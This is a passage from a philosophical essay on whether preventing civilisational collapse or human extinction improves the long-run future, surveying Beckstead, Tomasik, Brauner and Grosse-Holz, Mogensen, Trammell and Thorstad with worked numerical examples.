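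Several of these routes do not depend on the survivors having worse values. People who shared all our values could still run out of fuel or die in a second disaster. A defender of the replacement claim therefore cannot answer Beckstead just by showing that the survivors' values would be as good as ours.

He guesses that full recovery is significantly more likely than not, but calls the probability of failure highly uncertain. He admits that he would find it hard to formally justify his view that a collapse would do more harm than good in the long run. His argument shows that we have little reason to be confident of a full recovery, but it doesn't show that things would go badly.

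### Could a collapse do some good?

Beckstead considers three ways a catastrophe might lead to a better future. It could serve as a warning and make people prepare for worse catastrophes. It could interrupt a civilisation that harms animals and the environment. Or it could set technology back further than science and social progress, so that people would be wiser by the time they had to deal with dangerous inventions.

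Beckstead answers that people mostly learn about the particular danger that has just hurt them. People learned something about pandemics from the 1918 flu, but little about nuclear weapons. We could also correct many of the faults of modern civilisation with far less harm than hundreds of millions of deaths. He thinks it is difficult to prepare for a technology until it is close, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more than extra time. A commenter replied that the extra time might improve those people and institutions. Beckstead accepted that it might, but saw no reason to expect a collapse to slow technology more than social progress.

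MacAskill also thinks warnings have limited value. He says the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and that in some ways things are worse, because pandemics have become a partisan issue and confidence in vaccines has fallen.

The Black Death is a better example for the other side. It left surviving peasants in Western Europe with higher wages, more land and weaker obligations to their lords, as another commenter on Beckstead's post pointed out. Beckstead replied that even if the plague promoted social progress, an equally deadly event today could interrupt a kind of progress that did not exist then. That is a fair reason not to rely on the example, but the same reasoning also limits what we can learn from past disasters that did lasting harm.

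### Tomasik on war and cooperation

Brian Tomasik takes a downside-focused view. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he sets extinction aside and asks how a catastrophe would affect cooperation among the survivors. He thinks cautious, cooperative societies would be more likely to build AGI without causing vast suffering. A future in which rival countries raced to build it might be 10% worse or 1,000% worse.

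His argument depends mainly on war, which speeds up weapons research, makes governments more willing to take risks and leaves them less able to trust each other. He notes that international conflicts have led countries to develop nuclear weapons. Pandemics and environmental disasters could have similar effects if they made war more likely. Frightened or hungry people might also have less sympathy for others, especially for artificial minds that could suffer.

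He also lists possible benefits. Some of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through severe trauma or depression, so hardship might make a society more compassionate. Slower growth might give people more time to reflect, but it might also slow the growth of wisdom. If oil wealth helps repressive governments, as some political scientists believe, a world with less oil left might be more democratic. A shared danger might unite enemies. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate when they faced a problem that neither could solve alone.

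Tomasik finds these benefits speculative and observes that wars usually lead to more wars. In 2013 he thought a collapse would probably make the future worse on balance, though he called the question unsettled. Even if he had concluded the opposite, he would have opposed causing or supporting a catastrophe, because so many people care about preventing the immediate harm.

In a note added in 2015, he said he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would help someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered disease, might well cause extinction instead of leaving a more violent world. Suppose that the future without a catastrophe is worth −10, the future of a rebuilt society is worth −12, and extinction is worth 0. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing everyone, its expected value is 0.9 × −12 = −10.8, so preventing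 it gains 0.8. If the chance is 20%, the expected value is −9.6, so preventing it makes things worse by 0.4. Prevention neither helps nor harms, in expectation, when the chance of extinction is one in six.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, emphasises the other effect. He argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future were worse than extinction, because the same work also prevents catastrophes that would leave survivors with an even worse future. On these numbers, his argument holds for any danger at least five times as likely to leave survivors as to kill everyone.

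### A worked example

Suppose that humanity's original course has a value of 100. A collapse has a 10% chance of leaving humanity in a permanently reduced state, whose value we can treat as 0, and a 90% chance of leading to a recovery with a value of 95. The expected value after a collapse is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, a loss of 14.5 points. Ten of those points come from the chance of no recovery, and only 4.5 from the rebuilt society being worse.

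| Chance of recovery | Value of the rebuilt society | Expected long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | −14.5 |
| 90% | 100 | −10 |
| 90% | 111 | About 0 |
| 99% | 105 | About +4 |
| 50% | 95 | −52.5 |

If recovery has a 90% chance, the rebuilt society would have to be about 11% better than the original for the replacement claim to hold. A collapse improves the long run only if recovery is very likely and the rebuilt society is better, as in the fourth row.

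The last row uses roughly the odds that Baum and colleagues give once the survivors have lost industry. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* cites Derek Parfit's famous claim that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The figures support this claim if the chance of recovery is 90%, since the collapse loses 14.5 and extinction would lose another 85.5, but at 50% the collapse loses 52.5 and extinction would lose only another 47.5.

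A loss of 14.5% would not count as an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's standards, but it can matter as much as one if it is likely enough. Tomasik cites a 2008 survey in which the median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. If the remaining 9% were all collapses like the one in the example, the expected loss from them would be 0.09 × 14.5% = 1.3%, compared with 1% from extinction. A war could kill a billion people without bringing civilisation down, so 1.3% is probably too high. Even so, the result is close to Beckstead's estimate that the two kinds of event are about equally important.

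These figures assume a single collapse. In a computer model described in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a society that regains too little of its resources quickly exhausts them again and can go through three collapses and recoveries in 1,000 years. If each collapse reduced the value of the future by 14.5%, three would reduce it by 37%.

### Would a second draw of values be worse?

The main reason to expect a rebuilt society to be worse is that today's values may be partly the result of luck. If they are better than the values a typical history would produce, a society that starts again will probably end up with worse ones. Similarly, a student who gets an unusually high mark partly by luck will probably get a lower one on the next test.

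MacAskill thinks democracy is more widespread today than we should expect if history were run again, and that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less trusting, cooperative and impartial. For these reasons, he doubts that preventing extinction should always take priority over preventing smaller catastrophes.

Today's world compares well with the past. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, well over three quarters of all people lived in some kind of slavery or serfdom at the end of the eighteenth century. Today about 0.5% do, counting forced labour and forced marriage. In the early nineteenth century, less than 1% of people lived in a democracy.

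But almost all the societies in that comparison were farming societies. The argument works only if today's values are better than those of other societies that might have reached our level of technology, and there are hardly any independent examples of such societies in history. Even the comparison with the past depends on which societies we include. Slavery is absent among highly egalitarian hunter-gatherers, who probably live much as people did before farming, and it probably became widespread only after people settled in one place.

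The societies that reach our level of technology may also be unrepresentative of the societies that survive a collapse. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, mentions evidence that democratic and inclusive institutions help economies grow. If they do, the community that industrialised first and spread across the world might well be a democracy, even if most surviving communities were dictatorships. Tomasik gives China as a counterexample, since it has advanced technology without democracy. Selection of this kind makes a bad rebuilt society less likely but does not rule it out.

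Carlsmith observed that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, so our approval of today's values is weak evidence that they are better than those a society would typically end up with. OscarD shares this doubt but thinks the direct case for moral progress is strong enough to outweigh it. For example, we can explain why slavery is wrong without appealing to our own opposition to it.

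Another selection effect favours MacAskill's side. People in a world without democracies would probably never ask how often democracy arises, so our asking is some evidence that our history is unusually democratic. OscarD is unsure whether this reasoning works.

OscarD also tried to count how often democracy had arisen independently. He used the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations and found about four cases: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and the Tlaxcalans of Mexico. At that rate, forty isolated societies would have about an 89% chance of producing at least one democracy. He calls this weak evidence because it is hard to say which early societies were democratic or independent of one another.

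He disagrees more firmly with the claim that a nuclear war would mainly destroy democracies. North America and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would Russia and China. The places most likely to keep growing food through a nuclear winter include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. This answer is specific to nuclear winter, and a pandemic could spare different places.

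### How much would the survivors start again?

If today's values are unusually good, we should expect a society rebuilt after a collapse to keep some of that advantage. Suppose today's values score 80 and the average for societies with our technology is 60. If the survivors forgot everything, we should expect their descendants to score 60. If books and memories preserved half of today's advantage, we should expect 70. One commenter on *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022) suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99% of people died. The more people die and the longer recovery takes, the closer we should expect the new society's values to be to the average.

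Even without a collapse, society may lose some of the advantages it has by luck. If gradual change in peacetime would lower our own descendants' score to 74, the collapse makes the future worse by 4 points rather than 10.

If today's values are only average, a new draw would be as good as the old one in expectation, and the loss in the worked example would fall from 14.5% to 10%. The survivors might even do better than we did. Another of Aldred's commenters described a reading group that had discussed this possibility. If today's values are a typical result of the history since 1000 BC, people who start again with some of our ethics have a better starting point than people had then. The commenter also gave the opposing argument that we have been lucky to escape lasting rule by fascists or other dictators, and that people might fail to escape it after a severe collapse.

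Aldred asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully. He guessed that values would end up worse in 50 of them, similar in 20 and better in 30. One commenter guessed that they would be better in 55, and another in only 1. To calculate the expected loss, we also need to know how much better or worse the values would be. Suppose a world with values similar to ours is worth 100. If the worse worlds are worth 80 and the better ones 120, Aldred's odds give an average of 96, a loss of 4%. If the better ones are worth 140, the average is 102, so the collapse improves values on average.

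The order in which values and technology recover also matters. Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's post, pointed out that temporarily worse values could shape the first AGI and then become locked in. Suppose survivors need 200 years to regain tolerance and free institutions. If they could build AGI after 300 years, the bad period might have little lasting effect, but if they could build it after 100, their worse values might become permanent. Tomasik suspects that technology is more certain to return, because rival states need it to fight each other, while many can manage without democracy.

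## Is the world that would be saved worth saving?

With extinction, unlike a collapse that leaves survivors, we have to decide whether life in the saved world is worth living. If the saved future would contain more bad than good, K − C is negative and preventing extinction does harm.

### The case that survival is good on average

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that work against extinction does more good than harm in expectation. They take the total view for most of the argument. They also assume that nearly everyone who will ever live will live in futures where our descendants settle space, because space has room for far more beings than Earth does.

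They first imagine that humanity spreads into space much as it is today. Surveys suggest that most people are fairly content and feel good more often than bad. Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, since 93% of them live on factory farms. Wild animals are harder to judge, but many smaller species produce huge numbers of young that die painful deaths soon after birth. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders outnumber people by at least 100 million to one.

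Whether all this adds up to something good depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model in which the future is good if we weight each being by its number of neurons, but bad if we weight it by the square root of that number. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 small animals for every person, that a person has 10,000 times as many neurons as one of these animals, and that each unit of weight adds 1 to the total for a person and subtracts 1 for an animal. If we give each animal a weight of 1 and count neurons, the person adds 10,000 and the animals subtract 1,000, so the total is +9,000. If we take square roots, the person adds only 100 while the animals still subtract 1,000, so the total is −900. Nobody knows which weighting is right, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolating from the present can't settle whether the future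 would be good.

The paper's main argument is about what the people or other minds that control the future will want, since they will have powerful tools for getting it. Their wishes about how others should fare might match the wishes we would have after long and well-informed reflection, be the exact opposite, or be unrelated. Exact opposites are unlikely, because there are countless things to want and few of them are the reverse of what we would want. Even values that drift at random will mostly end up on things we are indifferent to. So we should expect future agents to put more effort into things we would consider good than into things we would consider bad.

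Competition might still weed out concern for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply with an argument from Paul Christiano, who thinks that in the long run selection favours patience, not selfishness, because altruists who care about the distant future have good reason to gather and defend resources. Brian Tomasik accepts this reasoning but points out that humane values have only mild control over today's world, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

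Indifference can also do terrible harm. People developed factory farming because they wanted meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. Future agents might treat vast numbers of sentient digital workers the same way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that a little happiness created on purpose could outweigh the side effects of much more ordinary work, an argument similar to that of the commenter who disagreed with Barnett.

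Suppose that future agents spend 1% of their resources on minds designed to be happy, 0.1% on minds designed to suffer, and the other 98.9% on ordinary work. For each 1% of resources, designed minds produce 100 units of happiness or suffering, and ordinary work causes half a unit of suffering. This gives 100 units of happiness and about 59 of suffering, for a net total of about +41. The total would be about −9 if work caused a full unit of suffering for each 1%, and about −19 if it caused half a unit but suffering mattered twice as much as happiness. Besides good intentions, the argument therefore requires that ordinary work not cause too much suffering and that suffering not count for much more than happiness.

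Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that settling space would be bad in expectation only on views that give suffering fairly strong priority. They claim that a majority of views concerned with welfare support their position, though not an overwhelming majority. They add that later generations could decide not to settle space, but this option is worth little because the agents who would do the most harm are the least likely to use it wisely.

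Finally, they argue, as Rozendal does, that work against extinction usually prevents collapses too. Relying partly on Beckstead, they estimate that the collapses it prevents add about half as much long-run benefit as the extinctions it prevents. Work on AI is an exception, because misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a collapse from which people recover. They add that much work against extinction promotes peace and cooperation between states.

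### Premises a pessimist can reject

It is possible to agree that few future agents will be cruel and still think that their future would be bad.

People disagree most about the premise that enough happiness makes up for any amount of suffering. In one hypothetical world, 10 million people each have a welfare of 100 and no suffering, for a total of 1 billion. In a second, 10 million people live in torment, each with a welfare of −100, and 3 billion others have lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. The total is 2 billion, so on the total view the second world is better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejects it may think that a large, mostly happy civilisation with a tormented minority is worse than no civilisation, however kind most of its members are.

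Another premise is that good lives are about as easy to create as bad ones. Many people think a really good life needs several things, such as friendship, knowledge, variety and contact with reality. If it needs five, and a future has an independent 80% chance of providing each, that future has only a 33% chance of providing them all. Severe pain alone, however, is enough to make a life bad. Anyone who thinks value is complicated in this way should expect many futures to miss most of the possible good and still contain a lot of suffering. Yudkowsky's argument that value is a narrow target may therefore be a reason to worry about how good survival would be, as well as about AI.

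Pessimists can also doubt that long reflection will lead future people to values a pessimist should welcome. The groups that fill most of space will probably be those that want to multiply, whether or not they are right to want it. They may think carefully and still accept a good deal of suffering in order to grow. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's terms, these groups might share the values that most people today would reach on reflection, and someone who prioritizes preventing suffering would still regret the outcome.

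A more practical doubt is whether growing moral concern reduces suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect concern for animals to keep growing until people reform or abandon factory farming, but they also note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. Artificial minds could be much easier to ignore than animals, because they might look like mere software. Past growth in moral concern is some evidence that people will eventually treat these minds well, but there may be a long and harmful delay, as there has been with animals.

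Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise most of these empirical doubts in their own article, and they think the result depends most on how much weight a person gives to suffering. More facts about the future would not settle disagreements about that weight.

### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

The strongest pessimistic view is that some lives are so terrible that no amount of happiness in other lives makes up for adding one of them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this extreme-sounding view from premises that many people find plausible. He examines what we would have to give up to reject it, without saying that we should accept it.

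He begins by comparing two populations with bad lives. In the first, ten billion people live long lives of constant agony. In the second, any number of people live lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. Many people think the first case is worse, however many people the second contains.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then even a single tortured life is. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 slightly bad ones. Then two would be no worse than 2,000, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the premise.

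The other main premise is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives. However happy a group of new people would be, it would be better not to add them to the world if they came with enough people whose lives were not worth living.

Let X be the people who already exist, Y any group of happy newcomers, and n the number of slightly bad lives that outweighs Y. Then:

X is better than X + Y + n slightly bad lives

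X + Y + n slightly bad lives is better than X + Y + one tortured life

It follows that X is better than X + Y + one tortured life. Since Y could be as large and as happy as we like, no amount of happiness makes up for the tortured life. Besides its two main premises, the proof makes three assumptions. The first is that we can always rank two populations. The second is that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that people who are the same in both outcomes do not affect the ranking.

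It seems almost certain that somebody in the future will have a terrible life, so the conclusion appears to imply that it would be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen gives two reasons why this does not quite follow. First, a life that nothing can outweigh may have to be so awful that we can doubt whether anyone will ever live one. Second, the conclusion is only about which outcomes are better, and we might have a duty to keep humanity going whether or not this makes the world better.

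Some people find the conclusion attractive because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. A few citizens walk away when they learn about the child, and many readers admire them. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the citizens' use of the child for their own benefit, which is wrong whatever it achieves. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would require destroying the city, he no longer feels that the city's happiness isn't worth her misery.

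To reject the conclusion, we have to reject one of the proof's assumptions. We might deny that we can always rank two populations, but Mogensen shows that this barely helps, because a weaker conclusion still follows: some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. For fewer than ten billion of them to have tortured lives, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion.

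Supporters of the total view reject the first premise. They think enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, just as enough mild headaches might be worse than one agonising death. Many people find this repugnant, but it allows supporters to say that a future with some terrible lives can be good.

The remaining choice is to deny that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones. One theory that does so gives each person's welfare two numbers, the first for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the second for more trivial ones. To compare two populations, we add up the pairs in each and look at the second totals only if the first are equal. A good human life might be (1, 0) and a slightly bad life (0, −1). One good life and a billion slightly bad ones then add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which is better than no lives at all. A tortured life might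 be (−5, −100), and six good lives would outweigh it.

This theory implies that a billion slightly miserable lives cannot count against a single good one. That seems too harsh if the miserable lives are human, but more people may accept it for insects. In either case, a defender of survival has to accept something that looks wrong at first, so we can't dismiss the pessimists merely because their view also has unwelcome consequences.

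David Benatar argues, without appealing to torture, that any life containing some pain is worse than never existing. He thinks the pain counts against the life, while the pleasure gives it no advantage over never existing, because nobody would have missed the pleasure. Mogensen finds a flaw in this argument. Benatar says that a mildly pleasant life with no pain, scored 1 in each half, is no worse than never existing. But a life scored 5 in the first half and −1 in the second seems better than this one, since the person gains far more in the first half than they lose in the second. If so, it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. Benatar could reply that accepting some pain for greater pleasure never makes a person better off, but very few people believe that about their own lives.

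### Farmed and wild animals

A person who thinks human lives are good may still think our survival is bad for other animals. Farms in the United States produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Farmers usually slaughter these birds at four to eight weeks old. In one study that Mogensen cites, about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Two agricultural economists who reviewed the evidence nevertheless concluded that the birds' lives are worth living. Mogensen suspects that if the economists are wrong, they are not far wrong. If the birds' lives are slightly bad, their suffering would not outweigh the best human lives on the theory that uses pairs of numbers, but it easily could on the total view.

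Wild animals make the question harder, because people have reduced their numbers. Mogensen cites estimates that populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over forty years. Whether this counts for or against us depends on whether wild animals' lives are worth living. A cod can produce a million or more young, and almost all of them die before they can breed. If these short lives contain more pain than pleasure, our destruction of habitats has prevented an enormous amount of suffering.

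Suppose a civilisation of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10, takes up land and water that could support 10 trillion small animals. The people's total welfare is 100 billion. If each animal would have a welfare of 0.1, the animals' total would be 1 trillion, and on the total view the world would be better without us. If each would have a welfare of −0.1, our presence gives us 100 billion units of welfare and prevents 1 trillion units of suffering. So even if our treatment of farm animals counts against humanity, the loss of wildlife can count in its favour.

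Another view, critical-level utilitarianism, is that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level. If we set that level at 1, an animal with a welfare of 0.1 makes the world worse by 0.9, even though its life is worth living. Many people who hold this view want to deny that a huge number of barely good lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Mogensen points out that they may have to accept that the world would be better without almost all of its wild animals, and that our effect on wildlife hardly counts against us.

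Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if humanity stays on Earth, most views concerned with welfare would favour preventing extinction, partly because factory farming will probably not last forever and people may learn to help wild animals. But if settlers took wildlife to other planets, they could create far more wild animals than people have ever displaced. Someone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer should therefore care much more about whether settlers spread wildlife than about whether humanity survives on Earth.

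### Why some pessimists still oppose extinction

People with downside-focused views might seem bound to welcome extinction, but many of them oppose it or spend their efforts on something else.

For people who focus on reducing suffering, the worst futures matter much more than ordinary bad ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world continues roughly as it is, with 1 unit of suffering, and a 10% chance of a future in space with a million units. Ending all suffering in the first future would prevent an expected 0.1 units, while making the second just one percentage point less likely would prevent 10,000. Writers on the subject call a risk of suffering on this scale an "s-risk." People could try to reduce such risks without ending everyone's future, for example by working to stop a cruel regime from taking power or to win protection for artificial minds before companies create them in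 large numbers.

Extinction also may not leave the universe empty, since an AI that killed everyone might go on to create many sentient minds for its own purposes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that even someone very pessimistic about humanity should probably want to reduce the risk that misaligned AI causes extinction. But an AI that shares almost all of our values could do more harm than one with unrelated values. If its designers taught it to create as many minds as possible but got its idea of happiness slightly wrong, it might fill space with miserable people. So a downside-focused person has reason to support careful work on alignment but to worry about work that only nearly succeeds.

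Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that future people could also find beings elsewhere in the universe who are already suffering, and help them. If settlers relieved more suffering than they caused, this would count in favour of survival even for someone who sees no value in creating happy people. There is no evidence yet that such beings exist, and people who expect settlers to cause suffering through indifference will doubt that they would help.

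Other reasons concern how to treat people who disagree. Most people want humanity to continue. A small group that wants less suffering will achieve more by helping to make that future kinder than by opposing it, because others can then work with the group. An attempt to bring about extinction would harm innocent people and, if it failed, might leave the world more violent. A person who isn't sure that suffering has priority over happiness also has reason not to destroy what people with other views consider immensely valuable.

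Brauner and Grosse-Holz test their conclusion on the most sceptical person they can imagine, someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering, does not expect to change their mind, and has unusual values that future people are unlikely to share. They think this person would find narrowly targeted work against extinction roughly neutral in value, though with great uncertainty, because it also prevents collapses and encourages cooperation, which partly makes up for the suffering that survival might bring. This result is much weaker than their article's title suggests, but it gives the pessimist little reason to oppose the work.

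A similar dispute arose in the late 1950s over whether it would be worse to risk nuclear war or to let a totalitarian power rule the world. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated the two as comparable dangers, since a war could end human life and total rule could take away what makes it worth living. Bertrand Russell argued that even a Communist victory would be better than extinction, because tyrannies can improve or fall, while extinction is final. The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed, arguing that free countries should accept some risk of war rather than surrender, and that their willingness to fight made both disasters less likely. Suppose that a year of life is worth −1 under tyranny and +1 in freedom, that extinction is worth 0, and that humanity has 1,100 years left. If the tyranny ends after 100 years, the future after surrender is worth 900, and if it never ends, −1,100.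 Surrender is then better than certain extinction as long as the chance of permanent tyranny is below 45%. But Hook was comparing surrender with only a risk of war, so he could prefer to resist even if he expected most tyrannies to end.

### Which world gets saved

Everything so far concerns how good the future would be on average. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Philip Trammell argues that even if the average future is very good, the future we get by preventing a particular catastrophe may not be. We need to know how good the future would be given that this catastrophe was about to happen and somebody averted it.

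His example is about human nature. Violence may keep declining until people live in peace forever, or people may always have some anger and impulsiveness that keeps breaking out in mass torture and world wars. A nuclear war is much more likely if people are incurably violent, so if we prevent one, the world we save is probably a violent one. In the extreme case, he says, the danger of war would act like a fuse, ending a violent world before it could do greater harm.

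Suppose that we are more confident in the peaceful possibility, and that either a deliberate nuclear war or an asteroid could kill everyone.

| | Peaceful world | Violent world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% | 30% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 100 | −100 |
| Chance of extinction in a deliberate war | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction from an asteroid | 1% | 1% |

Before we learn anything about wars or asteroids, the expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. The asteroid is equally likely in both worlds, so deflecting it doesn't change the probability that we live in either one, and the future we save still has an expected value of 40.

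A war is different because it is more likely in a violent world. The probability that the world is peaceful and a war is coming is 0.7 × 1% = 0.7%, and the probability that it is violent and a war is coming is 0.3 × 20% = 6%. So if a war is coming, the probability that the world is violent is 6 ÷ 6.7, or about 90%. The future that we would save by preventing the war has an expected value of about −79, even though the average future is good.

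This reasoning matters even if both worlds have good futures. If the violent world's future were worth 20 instead of −100, preventing the war would save a future worth about 28, and deflecting the asteroid would save one worth 76. Both would be worth doing, but for the same cut in risk, work on asteroids would achieve almost three times as much.

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that many catastrophes would be accidents. A false alarm or a faulty computer could start a nuclear war in a world of peaceful people, so such a near miss is not evidence that the future would be violent. Trammell replied that a group working to reduce nuclear risks, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, would still save violent worlds more often than peaceful ones if any of its work prevented deliberate wars. But he agreed that much of its work should also prevent accidents, so it might differ little from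 asteroid deflection.

Suppose each world also has a 20% chance of extinction in an accidental war, on top of the figures in the table. The probability that the world is peaceful and headed for war rises to 0.7 × 21% = 14.7%, and the probability that it is violent and headed for war rises to 0.3 × 40% = 12%. The future we save by preventing a war of either kind is then worth about +10. This value is positive when the chance of an accidental war is above about 13%. A measure that prevents only accidents, such as a more reliable warning system, saves a future worth 40 whatever the chance of deliberate war.

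Another commenter doubted that one war would tell us much about human nature. Violence may depend heavily on people's situations, and people differ greatly, so a leader who was about to start a war might not be typical of humanity and might act differently in other conditions. Even if most people today would do the same, later generations might learn to change, so the war would be much weaker evidence about the next million years than about the present.

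This reply also has a threshold. Suppose again that there are no accidental wars, and that a violent world has some chance of becoming peaceful if we save it, which would make its future worth 100. Preventing the war is good if that chance is above about 44%. A third commenter pointed out that Steven Pinker, whose work on the decline of violence Trammell mentions, attributes the decline mainly to social changes such as trade and the rising status of women. If Pinker is right, people have already become much less violent without much change in their instincts, which makes a chance above 44% easier to believe.

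A nuclear war could prevent a bad future only if it killed everyone. If violence is a fixed part of human nature, the survivors of a smaller war will be violent too, and the future they build may be as bad as the one the war interrupted. Since nuclear wars are more likely to leave survivors than to cause extinction, preventing one would usually save lives without making the long run worse.

Trammell's argument has more practical use when we compare ways of preventing a catastrophe. A programme to make people more cooperative prevents wars only if people do become more cooperative, in which case the world it saves is probably a good one. He makes the same point about efforts to widen people's moral concern. A measure that only keeps violent people from their weapons gives us no such reason to expect a good world. Another reader of the post suggested that this kind of analysis would favour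 work on AI over work on nuclear war, but would count against methods that might produce an almost aligned AI.

It is less clear how far we should trust these calculations, because the figures in the table are invented and nobody has good estimates of how likely war is under different theories of human nature. One reader who often reasons this way was not sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion. Trammell also asks whether our own decision to prevent a catastrophe should count as evidence about the future. A commenter thought it should, since people who restrain aggressors today make it more likely that others will do so later. If so, a prevented war is partly evidence that people tend to prevent wars.

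## Would another loss follow, or would others take our place?

Even if the world we save is good, a later catastrophe might destroy it. And if humanity dies out, others might eventually live the kind of lives our descendants would have lived. Either would narrow the gap between K and C, but the replacement claim holds only if the gap closes completely or almost completely.

### When the danger continues

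In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses a simple model to work out how much later risks matter. He credits it to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. Every such catastrophe in the model is extinction, with a value of 0.

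Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century. If it does, it gains v and then has the same prospects as before, which are worth W. So W = (1 − r)(v + W), and solving for W gives:

W = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century and each century of human life has value v, the future is worth 0.8v ÷ 0.2 = 4v. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

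Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v + W = v/r, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever r is. For example, halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is the same.

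For the peace treaty, cutting the risk of war from 20% to 19% was worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, provided K and C stayed the same. Here K changes with the risk, because later centuries are as dangerous as this one. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. People who think existential risk is very high often see the danger as a reason to put prevention ahead of almost everything else. Thorstad concludes that their pessimism weakens that case, because the world they want to save probably won't last long.

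Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v. An action that lowered the risk by a trillionth might therefore do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

The model gives some support to the view that another loss would follow. But a century of life for everyone on Earth is worth a great deal, and the gain does not fall to zero however dangerous later centuries are. For someone who thinks life is bad on the whole, v is negative, and the harm of preventing extinction this century is similarly limited to at most one century's worth.

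Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them and live better. If the tenth century from now would be worth 10v, the twentieth 20v, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% a century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100v, the same cut is worth 4.5v at the higher risk and 49,950v at the lower. Growth makes prevention enormously valuable only if humanity is likely to survive long enough to benefit.

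Lowering the risk in every century doesn't help much either. If we cut it from 20% to 18% per century forever, the value of the future rises from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of just over half a century's value.

### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technologies, and that those which learn to control them become much safer. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Survivors get this century, worth v, and have an 80% chance of surviving the next, which adds 0.8v. The same 80% chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth 999v, adds about 799v. Surviving this century is therefore worth about 801v, and raising the chance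 of it by two points is worth about 16v. Under a constant 20% risk, the same cut was worth 0.1v.

Thorstad calculates the value of this cut for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
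| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares this to a person's life. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and would probably live a long and happy life if you survived, it would make sense to spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. If you had a 20% chance of dying on every day of the coming year, you would almost certainly not survive the year whatever you did this weekend, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

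In the example above, the risk has to fall by a factor of 200. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, which could reduce the risk that much. *High risk, low reward* replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country began to act for everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

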